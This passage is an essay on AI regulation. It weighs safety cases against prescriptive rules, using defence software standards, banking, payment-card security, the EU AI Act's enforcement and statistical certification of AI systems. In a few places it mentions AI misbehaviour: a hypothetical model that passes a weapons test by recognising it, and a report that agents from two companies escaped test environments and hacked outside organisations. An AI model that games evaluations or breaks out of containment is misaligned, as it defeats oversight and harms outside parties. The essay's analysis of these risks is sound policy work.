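But the review also offers considerable support to defenders of safety cases. According to the extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave believed that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He described the actual one as a "tick-box" exercise, a failing that people usually attribute to checklists. The ministry was also under severe financial pressure. Its logistics organisation had a goal of saving 20% of its output costs by 2005/06, according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter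 of the review. Under the same pressure, the same people might have completed a list of prescribed activities just as carelessly.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. She thinks the task of arguing that a system is safe is itself the problem, mainly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a cargo-hold fire computer is safe will look for tests it passed, while one who has to find its faults will ask what kind of smoke it would miss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson lists resemble those Haddon-Cave found.

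The bias may also affect the regulator. The engineer Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related problem, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

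Leveson's claim favours prescription only if people judge safety more accurately under a prescriptive regime. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, interprets her as saying that they do, at least in the American oil industry. On this reading, people are more likely to accept an unsafe system when they rely on an argument for its safety than when they tick off specific protective measures during development.

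Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, was sceptical. In another thread on the same mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, he asked why designated engineering representatives in civil aviation did not suffer from the bias "in spades" (Ladkin, 2014). Most are manufacturers' employees, so they should be at least as vulnerable as the author of a safety case. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* had seen no difference in how assessors worked under the two regimes, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in both. Both replies rest on professional experience rather than measurement.

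Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend safety cases but concede more. They reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only after the system is finished, and they accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. But they point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth the cost. This is a problem for both sides, because a committee that prescribes an activity needs some reason to believe it works.

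One remedy for confirmation bias is to require developers to look for evidence against their own safety arguments. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, expect a safety argument to include evidence that its writers looked for counter-evidence and assessed its effect. The "defeaters" in Assurance 2.0 serve a similar purpose. This may reduce the bias but not remove it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research finding that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The remedy is also a small concession to prescription, since it names an activity that every developer must perform.

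### What happened to Britain's defence software standard

The Ministry of Defence has tried both approaches to software. It withdrew Defence Standard 00-55, which covers software, in favour of 00-56, which covers the safety of whole systems. Nine years later it brought 00-55 back in a different form.

| Standard | What it fixed | Who chose the development activities |
|---|---|---|
| 00-55 (1991, revised 1997) | Formal specification and verification of safety-critical software | Largely the ministry |
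| 00-56, Issue 3 (December 2004) | A safety case with an explicit argument and evidence | The contractor |
| 00-55, Interim Issue 3 (December 2014) | Five objectives for software and programmable hardware | An existing standard, usually civil, that the contractor and ministry agree on |

The original 00-55 was unpopular with the companies that had to follow it. According to Jones and Thomas, several of them tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the 1989 draft. The ministry went ahead and made the 1991 interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters land on ships. The full 1997 version kept the requirement for formal methods and used examples from SHOLIS.

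The ministry adopted a goal-based approach with Issue 3 of 00-56. Hamilton (2005) explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that this gave suppliers more flexibility, especially when they used off-the-shelf components. A contractor that buys finished software may be unable to redo its development with formal methods but still able to argue that the whole system is safe. Hamilton expected difficulties while suppliers and buyers learned to write and judge such arguments.

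The next edition, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), left both sides a great deal to negotiate. The contractor had to get the responsible official's agreement on its safety management plan, the format of its safety documents and the criteria for a tolerable risk. The standard set out the arguments a contractor had to make but did not specify how to develop the software.

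The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. It expected 00-56 to provide the missing software guidance, but Jolliffe (2014) reports in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Menon and colleagues cite the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter as a project that suffered from the lack of guidance. The project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. But the ministry had ordered these helicopters in 1995, so the change of standard cannot explain all their problems.

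To fill the gap, the ministry commissioned a guide to best practice, whose first issue appeared in August 2009. It told managers and assessors what to look for in a safety argument. The writers deliberately gave no explicit guidance to software developers, because they thought it would conflict with the goal-based approach. Developers who wanted to know what to do still had to look elsewhere, and many evidently did, since Jolliffe reports that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

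Jolliffe says 00-55 was re-issued because of this continuing demand and because the ministry needed "clarity and consistency" when it bought software. Parsons (2014), announcing a workshop on the draft in *New draft of 00-55 now available*, adds that people often blamed software for the failure of large government and industry projects.

The revived standard sets objectives instead of restoring the old requirement for formal methods. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, DE&S, lists five. Contractors must, for example, define the software's safety requirements, preserve those requirements when breaking them into smaller parts, and demonstrate that the software satisfies them. The prescriptive part comes from standards that other industries already use. The bulletin mentions DO-178, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508,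 and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

Under the Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for weapons and explosives, the supplier proposes a published standard that defines the development process and activities, and an accountable official has to agree to it. An independent evaluator normally checks how well the chosen standard fits 00-55. A supplier that picks one of three standards the ministry has already adopted, and follows the instructions for using it, can skip that check because the 00-55 committee has already done the comparison. A supplier can do something else, but has to do more work to justify it.

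According to the code, the two requirements suppliers most often overlook before signing a contract are agreeing on the standard and agreeing on the extent and depth of the evidence. Without the second agreement, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing. The Ministry of Defence's 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), replaced every "should" with the firmer "shall" to avoid "commercial ambiguity", although projects can still tailor the requirements.

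Supporters of prescription can cite the episode because a buyer with decades of experience found goals alone too vague. It is weak evidence about safety, because none of these accounts compares accidents or software faults before and after each change, and the ministry was cutting costs and reorganising in the same period. The solution also depended on civil standards that already contained detailed activities, and AI regulators could not borrow such standards in the same way.

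Companies can argue in committee for a weaker prescriptive rule, even if they may be unable to argue their way round the rule once it exists. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for software in the most critical continuous control functions, where the permitted probability of failure is no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour. Jones and Thomas report that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make those methods mandatory.

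### Goals in air traffic control and banking

The UK Civil Aviation Authority applied goal-based rules to air traffic control software. Its SW01 regulation required companies to argue, among other goals, that the software's safety requirements were valid and that the software satisfied them. Penny and colleagues thought there were good technical and commercial reasons for this approach, but that it would work only if regulators dealt with the practical problems of applying it.

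Jones and Thomas recount an episode that suggests one such problem. When Britain's air traffic company, NATS, was considering a new system called iFACTS, someone at a meeting objected to giving the authority formal proofs as part of the safety evidence, worried that it would then always require evidence that strong. NATS went on to buy the system, which its developer successfully built with formal methods. But the objection made commercial sense, because when a rule leaves the amount of evidence open, a company that offers its best evidence may make its next approval more expensive. A fixed list reduces this incentive to hold evidence back.

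Broad principles lost favour in banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain's Financial Services Authority had promoted principles-based regulation, which set general standards, such as conducting business with integrity, and let firms' managers decide how to meet them. In March 2009, after several large banks had needed rescue, the authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The authority began to supervise firms more intrusively and became less willing to rely on managers' judgement.

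Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that principles can build trust between a regulator and the firms it supervises, but need that trust to work. Principles are also not credible without enforcement, yet too much enforcement can destroy the approach. A firm that fears punishment for a reasonable interpretation will ask for detailed guidance and follow it to the letter, and the principles gradually become rules.

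Detailed rules did not work well in the financial crisis either. Banks also had to follow elaborate international rules on capital, and many held mortgage securities that those rules treated as low-risk. Compliance was easy to check, but the rules' measure of risk was wrong.

### Fixed activities for AI companies

Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is much the same worry as Sants had about bankers. Several laws and proposals therefore require particular activities, although they differ in how much detail they fix:

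- **The EU AI Act:** Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office.
- **California's SB 53, signed in September 2025:** Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.
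- **A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025:** Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The reporting deadline in the Californian law is close to a prescriptive rule, because an official can check whether a company met the date. The duty to evaluate a model is much looser. Unless someone also specifies the test, a company could meet it with a month of expert testing or an afternoon of easy questions. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a regulator requiring developers to follow a set protocol when they evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.

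They nevertheless favour broad principles for most requirements at first, with more rules later. Their advice depends on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They say a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people dispute these assumptions. A supporter of prescription would dispute the second, since officials with limited expertise may find it easier to enforce one published test than to spot the flaws in a different argument from every company.

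The main objection is that nobody yet knows which tests the rules should require. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule is a requirement that developers fine-tune models "using reinforcement learning from human feedback". A regulator that adopted this rule would tie companies to one training technique without evidence that the technique makes a model safe. Developers with a better method would have to wait for an amendment or use both.

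A required test can also create false confidence. Rushby points out that a generic standard may require too little scrutiny of part of a particular system, and that people may not notice because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard. Suppose a law required a test on biological weapons and allowed the release of any model that scored poorly. If a dangerous model scored poorly, perhaps because it recognised the test, the developer would have obeyed the law, and officials would have little basis for stopping the release.

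This objection is much weaker against activities whose value does not depend on predicting a model's behaviour, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, keeping test records, giving outside testers access and reporting incidents by a deadline. An inspector can check each of these without certifying that the model is safe. A similar rule would not have settled whether the Nimrod's fuel system was dangerous, but it would have exposed how many of its hazards were still unresolved.

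A regulator could require developers to run certain tests but let them choose the technique. Jones and Thomas describe a similar standard at IBM's Federal Systems Division. Programmers had to explain why each loop in their code would achieve its aim. The standard gave an example explanation but let them write theirs in their own way. An AI rule could likewise require every developer to test for a named danger and publish its method and results, and could include a worked example for newcomers. Every company would have to run the test, but could improve it without waiting for a new law.

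## The case for starting with objectives and adding rules later

Lawmakers can start with broad principles and add more specific rules over time, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. At first, a law might require only that developers reduce the risks from their models "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent outsiders would closely watch how each company did this, while governments urgently built the expertise to judge the results. As best practices emerged, more of the requirements would become rules.

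The proposal depends on close oversight, because without it each company would judge for itself whether it had met a broad duty. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to be able to demand information, investigate and correct bad practices. They suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. These measures would apply only to the few companies at the frontier.

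The principles proposed by Schuett and colleagues are vaguer than the objectives in DO-178C. An assessor can work out what evidence to ask for from the objective "the source code complies with the low-level requirements", but not from the principle "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum, and DO-178C would fall somewhere in the middle. An objective-based standard could be a stage between the initial principles and the later rules.

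Requirements can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules for power plants but started moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that these regulators initially knew more than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology first, whereas most expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies.

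### Which practices are ready for rules

Schuett and colleagues choose between objectives and rules separately for each requirement. They ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the company's incentives match the public interest. They then ask whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should supply the detail, which depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whose incentives are sound.

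They apply these questions to nine practices from a list that the British government published in 2023:

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Abstract | Experts disagree about the thresholds and about which safeguards are enough |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | Methods change quickly, and developers know best how to bring out their own models' abilities |
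| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls | In between | Security experts know a great deal, but the right controls depend on details of each system |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Software companies have established programmes to copy, but often nobody knows how to fix a model |
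| Identifiers for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Existing standards on the origin of digital content offer a starting point |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, with firmer rules on access for outside researchers | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls and audits of training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks that a dataset can create |

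They call their method a coarse tool and admit to substantial uncertainty about the exact positions. Still, the practices they consider ready for rules mostly concern what a company discloses or labels, while requirements for changing the model or measuring its dangers stay abstract. Their suggestion closest to DO-178C concerns misuse. Standards bodies would set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and developers would choose the techniques.

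The recommendation on model evaluations is the most open to challenge. Schuett and colleagues want to avoid detailed testing requirements even in voluntary standards, because a developer's own staff are best at elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. That is a good reason to let the staff run the tests, but a weaker one for letting the company decide how much testing is enough. A regulator could set a minimum that developers could exceed if they chose.

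### When a rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Kaplow uses "standard" in the legal sense of a broad duty, such as driving at a reasonable speed, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards, when judging what someone did. Rules take more effort to write, but broad duties take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the duty requires and an official has to work it out again.

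Rules are therefore more worthwhile when the same conduct recurs often. Let F be the extra effort of writing a rule instead of a broad duty, s the effort saved each time someone applies the rule, and n the number of times people apply it before it becomes outdated. The rule is worth writing if n × s is greater than F. A motorway speed limit easily meets this condition because millions of people drive on motorways every day.

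Detailed rules for frontier AI would apply to far fewer cases. If five developers each released four major models a year, there would be 20 releases annually. If a detailed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities cost €6 million more to write than a broad duty to test, and saved €100,000 in legal and expert work on each release, it would break even after 60 releases, or three years. If new methods made it obsolete after 18 months, it would have covered only 30 releases and recovered half its extra cost. A standard form for reporting test results might cost an extra €200,000 and save €20,000 per release, so it would break even in six months.

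These invented figures lead to the same answer as Schuett and colleagues give, rules for reporting and broad duties for testing, but the answer is sensitive to s. If the regulator and the developer spent €1 million arguing over each release, the test protocol would break even after six releases. Having few companies favours broad duties only if each case is fairly cheap to judge, and a safety case for a frontier model may not be.

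The number of cases may also grow as training becomes cheaper and more companies can build models with abilities that only the leaders had a year or two earlier. A regulator might then write rules for capabilities it already understands and keep broad duties for the newest ones.

Official decisions can also make a broad duty more specific without a new rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, discusses how precedent and other legal interpretations change the law's content over time. If a regulator rejected one developer's tests as too easy and explained why, other developers would learn what to avoid. Precedents would accumulate slowly because there are so few developers, and trade secrets might keep regulators from publishing much of their reasoning.

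Drafting and legal costs also matter less than the risk of letting a dangerous model through. A bad test protocol could do that at every company at once, while under a broad duty an official could approve a dangerous model by accepting a poor argument. If either failure could lead to a catastrophe, a small difference in their likelihood would outweigh any savings in drafting and legal costs. Comparing those costs is therefore more useful for choosing reporting rules than for choosing tests.

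### One requirement at four levels of detail

The table shows four ways to word a developer's duty regarding the risk that a model could carry out cyberattacks, from the most abstract to the most specific.

| Level | Requirement | What a developer and an inspector could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The developer must reduce the risk of cyberattacks by its model to an acceptable level | Whether the developer had to test the model at all, and how much risk is acceptable |
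| Named activity | Before release, the developer must test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, involve outside testers and take account of the results | Whether the tests were hard enough, how much access the outsiders needed, and whether use inside the company counts as release |
| Objective | The developer must show that skilled testers, using tools a real attacker could obtain, cannot get the model to take over a defended company network, and must keep the records | Whether the testers were skilled enough, whether the network was realistic, and how many attempts are enough |
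| Protocol | The developer must run version 3 of a named set of 200 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and may not release a model that completes more than 10 tasks | Whether the developer used the right version and settings, and whether it had trained the model on the tasks |

A test's result can depend heavily on details such as the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. A developer that tries once will probably see it fail, but over 50 attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Under the principle or the named activity, the developer could report the single failure and say it had tested the model. An inspector who disagreed would have to show that one attempt was unreasonable.

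The objective gives the inspector a better argument, because real attackers can try more than once, but the two sides could still disagree about whether 50 attempts are realistic. The protocol sets the number of attempts, so an inspector could rerun the tasks and count the successes without judging how attackers behave.

But like any required test, the protocol would let a developer release a dangerous model that happened to score poorly. Under the objective, an inspector with other evidence of the danger could reject the developer's claim. A regulator could combine the two by making the protocol a minimum and also requiring the developer to show that the objective is met. Developers would do more work, but passing an easy or outdated test would not be enough for approval.

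### The layers of European law

The European Union's system resembles the proposal by Schuett and colleagues. The AI Act sets out broad duties, a code of practice explains how developers can meet them, and technical standards are supposed to add detail.

The Act's duty to test models for systemic risk is close to the named activity in the table. Developers must use protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve, without an amendment. The Act also contains some precise rules, such as the presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The amount of computation is fairly easy to check, but it is only a rough sign of danger.

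The code of practice came out in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to the most advanced models. It contains ten commitments:

1. Write and maintain a safety and security framework.
2. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
3. Analyse each of those risks.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going further.
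5. Put safety measures in place throughout the model's life.
6. Protect the model against theft and other security threats.
7. Send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model.
8. Assign responsibility for the risks within the company.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep further records and publish summaries where necessary.

Most of these leave important judgements to the developer. For example, each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The commitment on incidents is much closer to a rule. It requires an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

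The drafting process made the code less prescriptive. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out performance indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. It still had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final code has 10. This resembles what Schuett and colleagues advised, but it is not independent support for their advice, because one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups.

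Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, much as an aircraft manufacturer can propose an alternative to DO-178C. Signatories also had some time to adjust, since according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will not necessarily treat them as in breach if they have not implemented every commitment immediately.

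Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight than the code. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it has met the legal duties the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". The code does not provide this presumption, but under the Act companies can use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The European standards bodies have so far focused on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not on the duties of frontier developers.

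The standards are also late, since the standards bodies missed the Commission's original target of April 2025. Partly for this reason, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the main rules will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act first provided. The rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

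Any plan to add rules later depends on somebody writing them in time, and the delay shows that they may not be ready. The committees fell behind schedule even though high-risk systems are narrower than frontier models. The code of practice took less than a year to draft, which suggests that a small group of experts under a public authority can move faster than a standards committee. Drafting it that quickly meant leaving out much of the detail a standard would contain.

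### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating models and requiring developers to reduce risks. The Office can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

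The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office request a model's weights and source code for its own evaluations, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Office can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track its tests, which makes it harder to prepare a model for them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

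Schuett and colleagues thought a principle-based system would need oversight, and suggested placing officials in developers' offices. Hungary has since proposed something close to this, with EU safety teams inside the frontier companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, the Office expects a developer to have signed the voluntary code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If this is right, the code is already becoming the baseline for companies that did not sign it, before any standards body has acted.

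The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. According to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said such requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

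In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The cases may depend on whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing, which the broad duty does not settle. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. A specific rule on containing models during tests would have avoided this dispute, provided its drafters had foreseen the danger. Such a rule would be easier to write now that the incidents have happened, and Schuett and colleagues expect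 rules to develop this way.

Officials with access to a company still need to know what to look for. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing the law against definitions that the developers partly set themselves. Each company decides what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and no one compels it to disclose that these are decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what companies choose. This disclosure rule would give officials a record from which to write more specific requirements later.

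### Whether the seven assumptions still hold

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions. By late 2026, some of these held less well, at least in Europe.

| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly | Still holds |
| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Mostly holds, though developers now have a shared code |
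| Frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Probably still holds |
| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Still holds |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Holds for expertise, much weaker for access to information |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested |
| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest companies |

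The risks are still changing. On 9 October 2026 the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel also discussed whether people can monitor advanced models and what happens when AI systems improve themselves. A detailed rule written in 2024 would probably have covered little of this.

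Practices are settling more slowly than the law is developing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, an early attempt to make a broad duty more specific. But the Office also asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models in the Commission's *Call for participants*, so its own methods are still developing.

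Schuett and colleagues concede that the assumption about incentives could favour either approach. A company that wants to spend little on safety may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may also follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. They give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The main lesson they draw is that someone must watch developers closely under either approach.

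That makes the regulator's ability the most important condition. The new powers give the AI Office information that no European regulator had in 2024, but officials also have to understand it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* describes staffing before enforcement began. Forty people might be enough to examine a handful of developers, depending on their skills and how many models need attention at once.

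Nobody can yet say whether officials judge practices better than they write rules. By early December 2026 the Office had asked questions and received answers, but it had not announced whether it considered any frontier developer's safety practices adequate. If it can explain clearly why a particular company's testing falls short, that would support the assumption that officials are better at judging practices. If it can only ask for more documents, the case for fixed requirements would be stronger.

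### Rules with an optional objective

Adding rules does not have to close off other methods. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, applies to companies that handle card data. Its fourth version, published in 2022, gives them two ways to meet most requirements. Under the "defined approach", a company uses the control the standard describes. Under the "customized approach", it designs its own control and shows that this achieves a stated objective.

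For example, the defined control for passwords is a minimum length of 12 characters, or eight if a system cannot handle 12, with both letters and numbers. The objective is that an attacker cannot discover a password by making many guesses. A company with a better way to stop such attacks could use it instead. A few requirements allow no customised control, including the ban on keeping a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment.

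The customised route takes more work. The company has to document its control, analyse the risk, get senior management's approval and show that the control keeps working. The assessor has to devise new tests instead of using the standard's ready-made ones. The council intends the route for organisations with mature risk management, and companies that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use it. The card brands generally allow this self-assessment for merchants with fewer than six million transactions a year on their cards. The route's users are therefore mainly large merchants and service providers that already pay for a full assessment.

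This division fits Kaplow's reasoning. A great many shops handle cards in much the same way, so fixed controls save effort each time a shop applies them. A large company with unusual systems may gain enough from its own method to justify the extra work of defending it. The situation is reversed in frontier AI, where nearly every developer has the resources for a customised route but few tests are good enough to serve as the defined one.

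As tests improve, a regulator could borrow the layout of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, and publish each required test beside the objective it serves. A developer could substitute a better test if an assessor agreed that it met the objective, so the rules would not hold back companies with better methods. However, a business that uses a defined control under PCI DSS does not have to prove separately that it meets the objective, so under similar rules an AI company could keep using an outdated test because its model could pass it. To limit this, the regulator could give each required test an expiry date, after which developers would have to use a replacement or argue directly that they meet the objective.

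## The case for testing the finished system instead of the process

A regulator could also limit how often an AI system may fail and test the finished system against that limit, regardless of how the company built it. People call this approach "outcome-oriented", a term they sometimes also use for DO-178C because both leave the method to the developer. But DO-178C's objectives concern evidence from development, so software could meet all 71 Level A objectives and still fail in service because its requirements were wrong.

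Outcome-based requirements can be vague or precise. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) compares two rules for plants beside a railway. One requires that the plants not become a fire hazard, and the other requires that they stay at least three feet from the track. The railway can decide how to cut the plants under either rule, but only the second sets a distance that an inspector can measure.

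The case for testing the finished system is strongest when the standard sets a precise limit. Such a limit addresses harm directly, while plans and reviews are only indirect signs of safety. Companies can look for the cheapest way to meet it, and regulators don't have to rewrite it when methods change. Testers can also count how often a network misses a pedestrian without having to explain its weights.

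The weak evidence for checking the development process also supports testing the finished system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that the practices in standards such as IEC 61508 make software more likely to succeed. They thought it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following it shows about a system's dependability.

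Outcome-based regulation still needs somebody to test the systems. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. The aim is to make up for governments' lack of technical skill without letting industry write its own standards.

### A proposal for certifying AI statistically

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that AI laws require "acceptable risk" without giving a number or a way to check it. They propose a two-stage certificate. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. They compare choosing this probability to setting a speed limit, a decision that reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate and that engineers cannot make alone.

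In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test that needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, for example one of a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies within the permitted range.
3. Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and rescale them mathematically if they do not.
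5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
6. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit. The guarantee is statistical, so there is a small chance that the true rate is higher.

Assuming a normal distribution lets testers estimate the rate of failures they never observe. Suppose 1,000 altered images give wrong-answer scores that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when the score reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve puts the probability of failure at about one in a billion. But 1,000 scores provide little evidence about the shape of the curve that far out. If the real distribution has a slightly fatter tail, failures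 could be thousands of times more common than estimated.

A separate problem is the number of images needed to make the sampling margin small. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which they admit is very conservative. In its standard form, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. A computer testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years to test them all.

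The experiments that Levy and Perl describe support much looser limits. Researchers could calculate the exact failure probabilities of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, and the statistical estimates differed from them by less than 1%. The estimates took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks.

For language models with random typing errors in their inputs, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were around 94%. That is accurate enough to enforce a limit of one failure in 20, but not a limit of 10⁻⁹, which is more than a million times smaller than the error.

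Levy and Perl also explain how a car's automatic emergency braking system could earn a certificate. The authority would allow 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide that allowance among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no measured failure rate for such a system and call the example a proof of concept.

Even a successful test would miss some kinds of failure. The test starts from images the network gets right, so it does not count a pedestrian the network misses in clear conditions, and a regulator would have to limit those errors separately. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the range until the scores are, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The developer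 could then certify the model without covering the typing errors its users make.

### How many tests a claim needs

A developer can avoid assumptions about bell curves by running the system many times and counting failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e⁻ᵖⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the developer needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would complete them all without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

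| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
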